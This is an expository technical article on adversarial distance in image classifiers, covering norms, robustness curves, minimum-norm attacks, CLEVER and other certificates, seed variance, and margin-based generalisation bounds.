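# Adversarial perturbation distance as a measure of model robustness and generalisation

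## What adversarial distance is and what it is asked to show

The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes a classifier alter its decision. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as an image network that sorts photographs by the object in them. If a photograph of a panda has a very small adversarial distance, there is a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the network. Researchers call that copy an adversarial example. They also call the distance the minimal adversarial perturbation or the input margin, among other names.

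Engineers who have to vouch for a system want to know how much interference it can take, and they read a small adversarial distance as a sign that the model is brittle. Others want to know whether a model has learned something general from its training data or only fitted the examples in it, and some of them read a small distance as a sign of overfitting. It is not obvious that one measurement can be used to answer both questions.

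### The definition

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and choose the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes, as Mouton (2024) defines it in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, is the set of inputs at which their scores tie. The adversarial distance is the distance from an input to the nearest such boundary. For a classifier f and an input x, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, write it as

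Δ(x, f) = min ‖r‖ₚ  subject to  f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Here r is the perturbation, the list of amounts added to the input's features (for an image, its pixel values), and ‖r‖ₚ is its norm, a measure of its size. The most common choices are L2, the ordinary Euclidean length, and L-infinity, the largest change to any single feature. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of features changed.

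The formula lets the perturbed input fall in any new class. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) calls this kind of attack untargeted. A targeted attack must reach one chosen class, so its smallest perturbation is never smaller than an untargeted attack's. The term "adversarial distance" can mean something else in older papers. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) uses it for a score between 0 and 1 that predicts how hard it is to push an input into a given class. The paper calculates this score by counting features in a map of their influence on the output, rather than by measuring a length.

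### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the distance can be calculated in one line. Suppose a classifier has two features, weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5, so that its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and it decides "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The input (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so a perturbation must lower the score by 20 to reach the boundary. The size of the smallest perturbation that does this depends on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the formulas in the table below. The last column repeats the calculation after a change of units.

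| Norm | Divide the score by | Distance | Distance with the first feature in units ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | the largest weight | 20 / 4 = 5 | 20 / 4 = 5 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of the weights | 20 / 5 = 4 | 20 / 4.01 ≈ 4.99 |
| L-infinity | the sum of the weights | 20 / 7 ≈ 2.86 | 20 / 4.3 ≈ 4.65 |

Under L1, the smallest perturbation changes only the second feature, which has the larger weight, and ends at (3, −1). Under L2, it changes both features in proportion to their weights and ends at (0.6, 0.8). Under L-infinity, it lowers both features by 2.86. All three points lie exactly on the boundary, so any further step in the same direction flips the decision.

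If the first feature is a length in centimetres and is recorded in millimetres instead, the input becomes (30, 4) and the first weight becomes 0.3. The score is still 20, and the classifier makes the same decision about every object, yet the L2 distance grows by a quarter. The L1 distance is unchanged only because the smallest L1 perturbation doesn't alter the first feature.

For images, adversarial distance is measured in pixel values, which some software stores on a scale from 0 to 1 and some on a scale from 0 to 255. *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner, 2022) uses both scales, 0 to 1 for its regularised networks and 0 to 255 for its unregularised ones. A change of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale equals a change of about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, so raw distances from the two kinds of network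 can't be compared until they are converted to the same scale.

The choice of norm matters more as the number of features grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a perturbation that shifts each of them by the same amount can measure about 0.031 in L-infinity, 1.74 in L2 and 96 in L1. For a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every input's distance by the same constant, so relative distances stay the same. They can change when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues placed a set of points all at L2 distance 1 from a parabola and found that their L1 and L-infinity distances varied.

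Whether a perturbation counts as "small" depends on the data and the norm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares a classifier's average adversarial distance with the average perturbation needed to turn a training point into a training point of the opposite class. It considers the classifier not robust if the adversarial distance is much smaller. Rescaling all features by the same factor doesn't affect this comparison, but rescaling only one feature can change it.

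### From one input to a data set

Benchmarks usually report robust accuracy rather than adversarial distance. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a fixed size ε. Siedel and colleagues point out that this measure discards much of the information about robustness. If a model withstands every perturbation up to just below ε but can be fooled at ε on every input, its robust accuracy is 0%, the same as that of a model that withstands no perturbation at all.

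The robustness-perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε. An input counts as correct at ε exactly when its adversarial distance is larger than ε, with inputs the model misclassifies before any perturbation assigned a distance of zero. The height of the curve at ε is therefore the share of inputs with a distance above ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve this way. It equals one minus the cumulative distribution function of the distances.

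Suppose a model misclassifies one of five inputs (distance 0), and the other four have distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The curve of accuracy against perturbation size starts at 80% and falls to 60% at 0.5, 40% at 1, 20% at 2 and zero at 4. The area under it is 1.5, which is also the mean of the five distances. Some authors plot the error instead, so their curves rise. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which does not use true labels and shows only whether the decision changes.

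Two models' curves can cross, so their ranking at a single ε depends partly on which ε was chosen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an L-infinity perturbation size of 1/255, a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs chosen to raise the loss) had 62% robust accuracy, the highest of the four networks with some form of robust training. At 8/255 it had 8%, the lowest of the four. A network trained with a different robust loss fell from 57% to 27% over the same range. Scionis and colleagues varied ε under L2 in a standard ranking of defended models, and 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places.

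### Generalisation, overfitting and brittleness

A model generalises when it performs well on data it was not trained on. The generalisation gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on new data from the same source. The gap depends on both the model and the data set. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that LeNet, a small image network, had a gap of 43 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

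Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training data, so that a model performs worse on new data than it did in training. Test-set overfitting is a separate fault that arises when researchers repeatedly choose among models by their scores on the same test set, until the winning score partly reflects peculiarities of that set and overstates the model's performance. A large generalisation gap reveals ordinary overfitting, but test-set overfitting may not show up in the gap at all, because researchers have already used the test data to choose the model.

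Brittleness, by contrast, means small adversarial distances on inputs that the model classifies correctly, whatever the cause. The definition does not refer to new data. Ordinary generalisation concerns inputs that are usually assumed to be independent draws from one distribution, as Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. That assumption does not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

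Plotting accuracy against perturbation size ε shows how robustness and generalisation are related. One curve covers the training inputs and another covers held-out inputs, which are not used in training. At ε = 0 the curves give the training and test accuracy, so the vertical distance between them is the generalisation gap. At larger ε they measure robustness. Using adversarial distance to detect overfitting assumes that the curves' values at larger ε carry information about their values at ε = 0.

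It also matters which inputs the distances are measured from. Risse and colleagues use test data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* averages over training points, as does most work that tries to predict generalisation, because the aim there is to avoid needing fresh data. But training acts directly on the training points, and it can move the decision boundary away from them without doing the same for unseen inputs. A large average distance on the training set is then no guide to the distances elsewhere.

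### Input, hidden and output margins

Machine-learning researchers who study generalisation usually speak of margins, and Mouton warns that they use the word for three quantities. Two of these are the input margin, which is the adversarial distance, and the output margin, which is the difference between the scores of two classes, typically the winner and the runner-up. The output margin is easy to compute, but it can be inflated without moving the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights and bias of the linear example by ten raises the score from 20 to 200, while the L2 distance remains 4.

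A hidden margin is the distance to the decision boundary measured in the output values of an internal layer rather than in pixels. Like the input margin, it depends on the choice of units, but the problem is worse. Multiplying one layer's weights by a large constant and dividing by that constant in the next layer leaves every decision unchanged but makes the hidden margin arbitrarily large. Two networks that read the same images on the same pixel scale have comparable input margins, but hidden layers have no shared scale, so researchers have to normalise hidden margins, for instance by the spread of the layer's values over the data.

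One difficulty with measuring distance in input space is that realistic inputs fill very little of that space. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The thin region where realistic inputs lie is called the data manifold. A perturbation may stay on the manifold, turning one plausible photograph into another, or leave it for a point that no camera would ever produce. Adversarial distance is defined the same way in both cases, but a test set contains only points on the manifold, so test accuracy reveals little about where the decision boundary runs elsewhere. Goodfellow reports in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that one network classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses, with high confidence. Mouton therefore proposes a margin that takes an approximation of the manifold into account.

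### Where the question came from

By 2004, spammers were evading linear filters by making small edits to their emails. Modern research on the problem dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate neural networks for images had the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of it. They could reliably find small perturbations that changed a network's decision. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the altered pictures looked identical to the originals.

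Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recall that early explanations concentrated on nonlinearity and overfitting. Overfitting was a plausible explanation because a large network can memorise its training data, and fitting individual points could contort the decision boundary so much that it passes close to every input.

But Szegedy and colleagues also found that many perturbed images that fooled one network fooled others, including networks with a different architecture and networks trained on different examples. This is hard to explain if the cause is that a network fits chance patterns in its training sample. A network trained on another sample would fit different patterns, and its boundary would be contorted in different places, so an image built to fool the first network should not be especially likely to fool the second. That such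 images often fool both suggests that the cause is something the networks share, such as the structure of the data or the way they learn.

Goodfellow and colleagues report that common remedies for overfitting, namely dropout (switching off random units during training), pretraining and averaging several models, did not significantly reduce vulnerability. Softmax regression, a much simpler model than a deep network, was also vulnerable. The researchers propose that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, rather than because they overfit.

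This evidence rules out memorised accidents as the whole cause, but overfitting may still contribute. Two subsets of one benchmark share that benchmark's quirks, so networks trained on them could overfit in the same way. Overfitting might also shrink distances further in networks that would have had small ones anyway. Szegedy and colleagues also found that training on adversarial examples could act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting, which suggests that overfitting and adversarial vulnerability are related.

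Two claims need testing. The first is that a small distance means a brittle classifier. Siedel and colleagues take this view, treating the average distance as the classifier's robustness. The claim is true almost by definition for worst-case changes in the chosen norm, and the doubts are about whether anyone can measure the distance properly and whether it is informative about other kinds of damage. The second claim, that a small distance means an overfitted classifier, is empirical. It has a precedent in the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Mouton considers the relation between margin and generalisation well understood for support vector machines, but less clear for input margins in deep networks. Pavlitskaya and colleagues take a similar approach, looking for overfitting in the way a network's training accuracy falls as perturbations grow. For the second claim to hold,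 overfitted networks must have smaller distances than well-fitted ones on the same data, in the same norm and units, and overfitting itself must account for the difference.

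## How the distance is estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

A single division gives the exact adversarial distance for a linear classifier, but not for deep networks in general. Many deep networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is linear and the same calculation applies. But each additional unit can double the number of combinations of active and inactive units, and the nearest boundary may lie in any of them. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for the nearest adversarial example as a non-convex problem, so an algorithm can stop at a point that no small adjustment improves, although a much closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. Even checking whether any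 perturbation up to a given size changes the decision is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Researchers therefore bound the distance from two sides. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the decision. If it finds one of size 0.3, the distance is at most 0.3, regardless of how good the search was. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the decision, so the distance is at least that size. Certificates are much harder to obtain because the proof has to cover every point in a ball around the input, and for an ImageNet photograph that ball has about 150,000 dimensions.

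### Attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. It then shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The FGSM formula comes from treating the loss as linear near the input. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice is then to change every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. The linear approximation is exact for a linear classifier, so in the earlier linear example FGSM reaches the boundary at ε ≈ 2.86, the true L-infinity distance. FGSM is also effective against deep networks. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST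 digits.

FGSM always uses the full perturbation size ε it is allowed, so that size reveals little about the distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations. An evaluator can search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this search still follows only one direction.

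FGSM can overestimate the distance when the boundary is curved. Suppose a classifier's score is 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², and its output is "yes" inside the ellipse where the score is zero and "no" outside. The input (1, 0) scores 3. The gradient there has no x₂ component, so FGSM changes only x₁ and reaches the boundary at (2, 0), a distance of 1. But the point (1.6, 0.6) is also on the boundary, and its L-infinity distance from the input is only 0.6.

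DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, applies the linear formula repeatedly. For each other class, it approximates the predicted class's lead in score with a linear function at the current point. Dividing the lead by the length of its gradient gives the L2 distance to the approximate boundary with that class. DeepFool moves to the nearest approximate boundary, computes new approximations there, and repeats until the decision changes, usually after about three rounds. Some work on predicting generalisation uses a variant of DeepFool restricted to chosen directions.

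On the ellipse, dividing the score of 3 by the gradient length of 2 gives a first step of 1.5, to (2.5, 0). The decision changes there, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 1.5. The boundary is 1 away along that line, and the nearest boundary point, (1.33, 0.75), is 0.82 away.

Brau and colleagues measured how loose such estimates are on real networks. Their reference for each input was the smallest distance found by any of three methods, including DeepFool and a slow method modelled on the Carlini–Wagner attack. The slow method minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty for leaving the decision unchanged, and repeats the search with different penalty weights. On inputs fairly close to the boundary, DeepFool's average distance was 1.53 on MNIST, against a reference of 1.17, and 0.346 on CIFAR-10, against 0.283. The slow method came within about 2% of the reference on both datasets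 but needed some 30,000 to 50,000 network evaluations per input. The reference is itself only an upper bound on the true distance, so the true errors may be larger.

Current minimum-norm attacks adjust the size of the perturbation during the search. Scionis and colleagues built one called APGD-min, which works as follows:

1. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient, much as DeepFool does, and takes this as its first radius.
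2. It takes a gradient step that raises the loss, then pulls the result back inside the ball of the current radius.
3. If the decision has changed, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise it expands the radius.
4. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best adversarial example found.

The adjustments to the radius get smaller during the run. Even this method can get stuck. On the ellipse, every gradient along the x₁ axis points along that axis, so a run that starts at (1, 0) never leaves the axis and can't find a distance below 1. A run that starts from a random point slightly off the axis can reach a distance of 0.82. Evaluators therefore repeat attacks from several random starting points.

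All these attacks follow gradients, which can be misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking as the condition in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples that do exist, and treats it as a matter of degree. Masking can arise by accident, or a designer can cause it by adding a step that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attack then returns a large perturbation or none at all, so the network looks robust.

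### Certificates and the CLEVER estimate

One kind of certificate relies on a limit to how fast the winning class can lose its lead. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove a general version. Suppose the winning class c leads class j by f_c(x) − f_j(x), and that within a radius R of the input the gradient of this lead is never longer than L_j. A perturbation of size d can then reduce the lead by at most L_j · d, so

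distance ≥ min( R, smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j over all rival classes j )

L_j is called a local Lipschitz constant. The gradient's length is its Euclidean norm for L2 distances and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for L-infinity distances.

On the ellipse, the gradient's length is at most 5.23 within 0.6 of the input, so the L2 distance is at least 3/5.23 ≈ 0.57. The true distance is 0.82. The bound depends heavily on the chosen radius. Within a radius of 5, the gradient's length can reach 40, which lowers the bound to 0.075, a correct but nearly useless value.

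Finding the steepest gradient in the ball is hard for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the gradient's length at each and keep the largest, then repeat this 500 times. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, limits the shapes that the distribution of such maxima can take. They fit one of these shapes, the reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. They use that upper end as the estimate of L_j and divide the lead by it to get the CLEVER score.

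If the score exceeds the size of a successful attack, it is wrong as a lower bound. Weng and colleagues checked for this error on three ImageNet networks. Under L2, the score exceeded the size of the Carlini–Wagner attack on at most 4% of images for two of the networks, but on 15% to 25% for the third, Inception-v3. Under L-infinity, they found no such cases. A score that passes this check may still be too high, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

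Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which every pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere and jumps only at isolated points, which random samples virtually never hit. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, although the network is about as easy to fool as it was without the rounding.

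Strictly, CLEVER applies only to functions without jumps. Goodfellow meets this condition by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp, which can be made narrow enough that the chance of sampling it is arbitrarily small. The same problem can arise without any deliberate defence, because computers can round a small gradient to exactly zero. A user who gets a good score can't tell from the output whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

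*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids the rounding problem at the output, and that its many random samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. The paper substitutes a smooth approximation for a layer with no usable gradient. Goodfellow had already granted that this works when the evaluator knows the layer is there, but it does not help with masking that nobody has noticed.

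### Bracketing the distance

Siedel and colleagues calculated both an upper and a lower estimate for each image. The upper estimate was the smaller of the distances found by two attacks, and the lower was the CLEVER score. The first attack takes very small gradient steps (0.0003 per pixel under L-infinity) and stops as soon as the decision changes. The second attack varies with the norm. They needed their own stopping rule because several attacks in a popular software toolkit used their whole allowance or returned loose distances.

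The table gives results on 500 images for three CIFAR-10 networks: a standard one, one trained with extra image alterations that included random noise, and one trained adversarially.

| Network | Norm | Mean distance from attacks | Mean CLEVER score | Share of CLEVER scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Noise-trained | L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
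| Standard | L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | about 15% |
| Noise-trained | L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | about 18% |
| Adversarially trained | L2 | 1.78 | 0.40 | about 14% |

For the noise-trained network under L-infinity, CLEVER's average estimate of the lower bound is higher than the average upper bound. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise smooths the network at random points, which are the points CLEVER samples, and leaves steep places between them. More sampling reduces the errors only slowly. Under L2, raising the number of samples per estimate from 25 to 512,000 cut the share of impossible scores for the standard network from 37% to 15%, but raised the computing time from a quarter of an hour to more than 18 hours.

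The upper estimates are more useful because they rank the three networks in the expected order and separate the first two far better than robust accuracy does. At an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255, the standard network has 0% robust accuracy and the noise-trained one has 1.4%, although the noise-trained network's mean distance is twice as large. However, for the adversarially trained network, both attacks failed on 4% of the images, and Siedel and colleagues assigned these images the largest distance found on any other image. The true distances could be larger, so a mean that includes these substituted values is not a strict upper bound.

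Brau and colleagues instead bound the error of a single upper estimate. From the input they follow the gradient in a straight line, and find by repeated halving where the line crosses the boundary, at some distance t. The true L2 distance d can't exceed t. They prove that close to a smooth boundary, the gradient points almost directly at the nearest boundary point, so t can't be much too large either:

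t/ρ < d ≤ t

Here ρ is a number between √2 and 2 that the user picks. On the ellipse, t is 1 and d is 0.82, so t/d is 1.22.

The lower half of this bound holds only for inputs within some distance σ of the boundary, and σ shrinks as the boundary bends more sharply. Calculating σ would require knowing how the network behaves everywhere near its boundary, so Brau and colleagues estimate it from sample inputs. With ρ ≈ 1.46, they estimated σ at 0.59 for their MNIST network but only 0.13 for CIFAR-10. Among inputs within the estimated σ of the boundary, the lower bound t/ρ failed in 0.12% to 0.54% of cases across four data sets, meaning that it exceeded the smallest distance found by attacks. CLEVER failed in 32% to 67% of cases, but it was limited to 20 gradient evaluations, a tiny fraction of what its designers recommend. The rare failures of t/ρ show that the estimated σ is sometimes too large,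 so in practice the method gives a good estimate of the distance near the boundary but does not certify it.

### How close attacks come to the best known result

RobustBench, the standard public ranking of defended image models, relies on attacks alone. It reports robust accuracy at one fixed ε for each of the L2 and L-infinity norms, using a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of the gradient attack that APGD-min adapts, and the others are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. For each norm, AutoAttack yields one point on the robustness-perturbation curve and no distances. A high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and the result does not show which.

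In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues compare seven minimum-norm attacks that together cover the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. They ran each attack in its basic form, then aimed it at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the method allows, restarted it from five random points. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any run found. The curve built from these distances is the "attack frontier", the most pessimistic estimate of robustness these attacks can produce.

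Their Attack Optimality Index measures how close a single attack comes to that frontier. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the frontier, and A₀ the model's accuracy on unperturbed images multiplied by the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. Then

index = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

For the five inputs from the previous section, with distances 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, A₀ is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and A* is 1.5. If an attack finds a distance of 3 instead of 2 for the fourth input and the correct distance for the others, its area is 1.7 and its index is (3.2 − 1.7)/(3.2 − 1.5) = 1.5/1.7, or 88%.

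Running the whole pool of attacks takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations that need less. Their procedure repeatedly adds whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, improves the average index most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table compares the 12,000-query combination with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

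| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at the usual ε at least as low | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A stronger attack leaves lower robust accuracy because it fools the model on more images. The new combination's largest gain over AutoAttack was on an ImageNet defence under L2, where it left 15.5% robust accuracy, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under L-infinity, the norm the field has concentrated on, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual ε.

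The index comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the frontier comes from the same pool as the combinations and the researchers had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining ten points with straight lines. The comparison of robust accuracy has neither problem, although AutoAttack usually made fewer queries.

The choice of ε affected the ranking of defences more than the choice of attack affected the scores. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as ε changed. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two. The norm also affected the ranking. When defences were ranked by the area under the whole curve, the best CIFAR-10 defence under L-infinity came sixteenth under L2.

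Since more queries can only lower a model's curve, the researchers suggest saving computation by rejecting a new defence if it already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000. The new defence would still look worse if both were tested with 12,000 queries. This doesn't prove that the established defence is more robust, because a stronger attack might still lower that defence's curve.

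Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. An index of 99% means that an attack nearly matches the best results from the pool. If masking defeats every attack in the pool, the index stays high even though the estimated distances are too large.

### Certified robustness across random seeds

Even a perfect measurement describes only one trained network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) studied how much the result changes when only the random seed for training changes. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in NASA images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, so the networks within each group were almost equally accurate.

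For each network, Le and Cao took the first 100 test images and tried to prove that no L-infinity perturbation up to ε changes the decision. They used α,β-CROWN, a program that computes bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. They allowed five minutes per image.

On MNIST at ε = 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. On the Mars images, the spread in certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. Le and Cao also collected 11 papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Le and Cao used ordinary training for their own networks, and methods designed for certification may vary less, but the size of the variation relative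 to the reported improvements is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds.

Part of the MNIST spread comes from measuring at a single ε. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. At that rate, a spread of 29 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in certified distance, roughly 14% of 0.007. The same ten networks would probably have looked much more alike if compared by mean distance. The certified share also counts only proofs completed in time, so some of the variation may come from how easy each network is to verify.

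Le and Cao then split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99, so some seeds really had produced networks that were easier to certify, at least on images of this kind. On the Mars images the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, so a seed's result on one test set would be a poor guide to its result on another. These figures are rough because they come from only ten networks and 50 images per half. At most values of ε the Mars networks differed by only 5 or 6 points, not much more than chance could produce with 100 images, so there was little real difference between them to detect in either half.

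### What to report with a distance

A published distance should be accompanied by its norm, its pixel scale and a description of the inputs it covers. Weng and colleagues leave out images that the network already misclassifies, while Siedel and colleagues count their distance as zero. For the five inputs above, the mean is 1.5 with the misclassified input and 1.875 without it. For targeted attacks, the distance also depends on the target class. In Weng and colleagues' tests on Inception-v3, the mean L2 distance was 0.63 when the target was the least likely class and 0.29 when it was the second most likely class.

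Evaluators who report a distance should say whether it is an upper bound, a proven lower bound or an estimate such as CLEVER. An upper bound means little unless they also list the attacks, the number of steps and restarts, and how they handled inputs on which every attack failed. They should also say whether they tried an attack that uses no gradients, since a large distance may otherwise be due to gradient masking. For a proven lower bound, they should give the time limit and the exact model that the proof covers. Randomised smoothing, a popular technique, certifies a new classifier that averages the original's decisions over many noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee does not apply to the original.

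A paper that makes a claim about a training method or an architecture should measure the distance on models trained from several random seeds and report the spread between them. Where possible, papers should report the whole robustness-perturbation curve as well as the mean, because two models with the same mean distance can differ greatly in how many inputs lie very close to the boundary.

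## Proofs that link large distances to low test error

Researchers valued large distances long before deep learning. Vladimir Vapnik introduced large-margin linear classifiers in 1982, and the first rigorous bounds on their test error followed in 1998, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky recount in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017).

### The support vector machine

The simplest support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training point. The distance to that point is the margin γ, the smallest L2 adversarial distance in the training set.

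A wide margin limits test error because it limits which labels the classifier could have fitted. Take m inputs of length at most R, and suppose that for every possible labelling of them, some boundary through the origin separates the classes with margin γ. Write w for the boundary's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and yᵢ = ±1 for the labels. Each point then satisfies yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ γ, and adding these up gives

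mγ ≤ w · Σ yᵢxᵢ ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖

If fair coin flips choose the labels, the squared length of that sum averages at most mR², so at least one labelling makes the length at most R√m. Then mγ ≤ R√m, so m ≤ (R/γ)². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, these classifiers can fit arbitrary labels on at most 100 points. If one of them separates 60,000 training points with that margin, the labels must follow a pattern.

A standard bound quantifies this. For a γ fixed in advance, the test error is at most the share of training points that are misclassified or closer than γ to the boundary, plus 2R/(γ√n), where n is the number of training points, plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. In the example, the middle term is 2/(0.1 × 245) ≈ 0.08, and it does not depend on the number of features.

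Many support vector machines first map the inputs into another space and draw the flat boundary there. Their margin is a hidden margin, measured in that space, so the bound does not concern distances between the original inputs.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, also recall an earlier result that training a support vector machine amounts to minimising the training loss under the most damaging adversarial perturbation of the training points within a fixed budget.

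### Cutting the input space into cells

The argument above depends on a flat boundary, which deep networks don't have. Xu and Mannor proved a theorem that applies to any learning algorithm. Cut the space of input-label pairs into K cells before looking at the training data. Suppose that whenever a training example shares a cell with some other possible example, the model's losses on the two differ by at most e. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

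|expected loss − training loss| ≤ e + M · √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample is unrepresentative. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then M = 1 and the left-hand side is the size of the generalisation gap.

The proof splits the gap into two parts:

1. Pretend that new examples fall into the cells in exactly the same proportions as the training examples did. Each new example then shares a cell with training examples, and its loss differs from theirs by at most e. This part contributes at most e.
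2. Correct for the true proportions. A cell that holds 3% of the training data may hold 4% of all data. Each such discrepancy costs at most M times its size. The total discrepancy is large only if some union of cells is badly over- or under-represented. There are 2^K unions, each of which is unlikely to be far off, and allowing for all of them at once produces the K ln 2 under the square root.

Adversarial distance affects e. Suppose every training input is at least γ from the decision boundary, and each cell is narrower than γ and has a single label. Any new example in the same cell as a training example then has the same label and gets the same prediction, so e = 0. The drawback is that a smaller γ requires more cells.

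The bound grows exponentially with the number of features when each feature's range is cut in half. With two classes and d features, this gives K = 2 × 2^d cells. If n = 60,000, M = 1 and the δ term is left out, ten features give 2,048 cells and a bound of about 0.22. Twenty features give about two million cells and a bound of about 7, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. Reducing that bound to 0.22 would take 61 million examples. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the bound is a number with 116 digits.

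Even this calculation assumes very large margins. If features run from 0 to 1, the halved cells are 0.5 wide, so a margin guarantees e = 0 only if every training input has an L-infinity distance of about 0.5. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Siedel and colleagues measured had a mean distance of about 0.005. Cells of that width require dividing each feature into 200 pieces, which raises the bound to 1.36 with only two features.

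The requirement that every training point have a large distance is easier to relax. Xu and Mannor prove a version that allows some points to lie close to the boundary but increases the bound by their share of the training set. For example, ignoring the closest 5% adds 0.05 to the bound.

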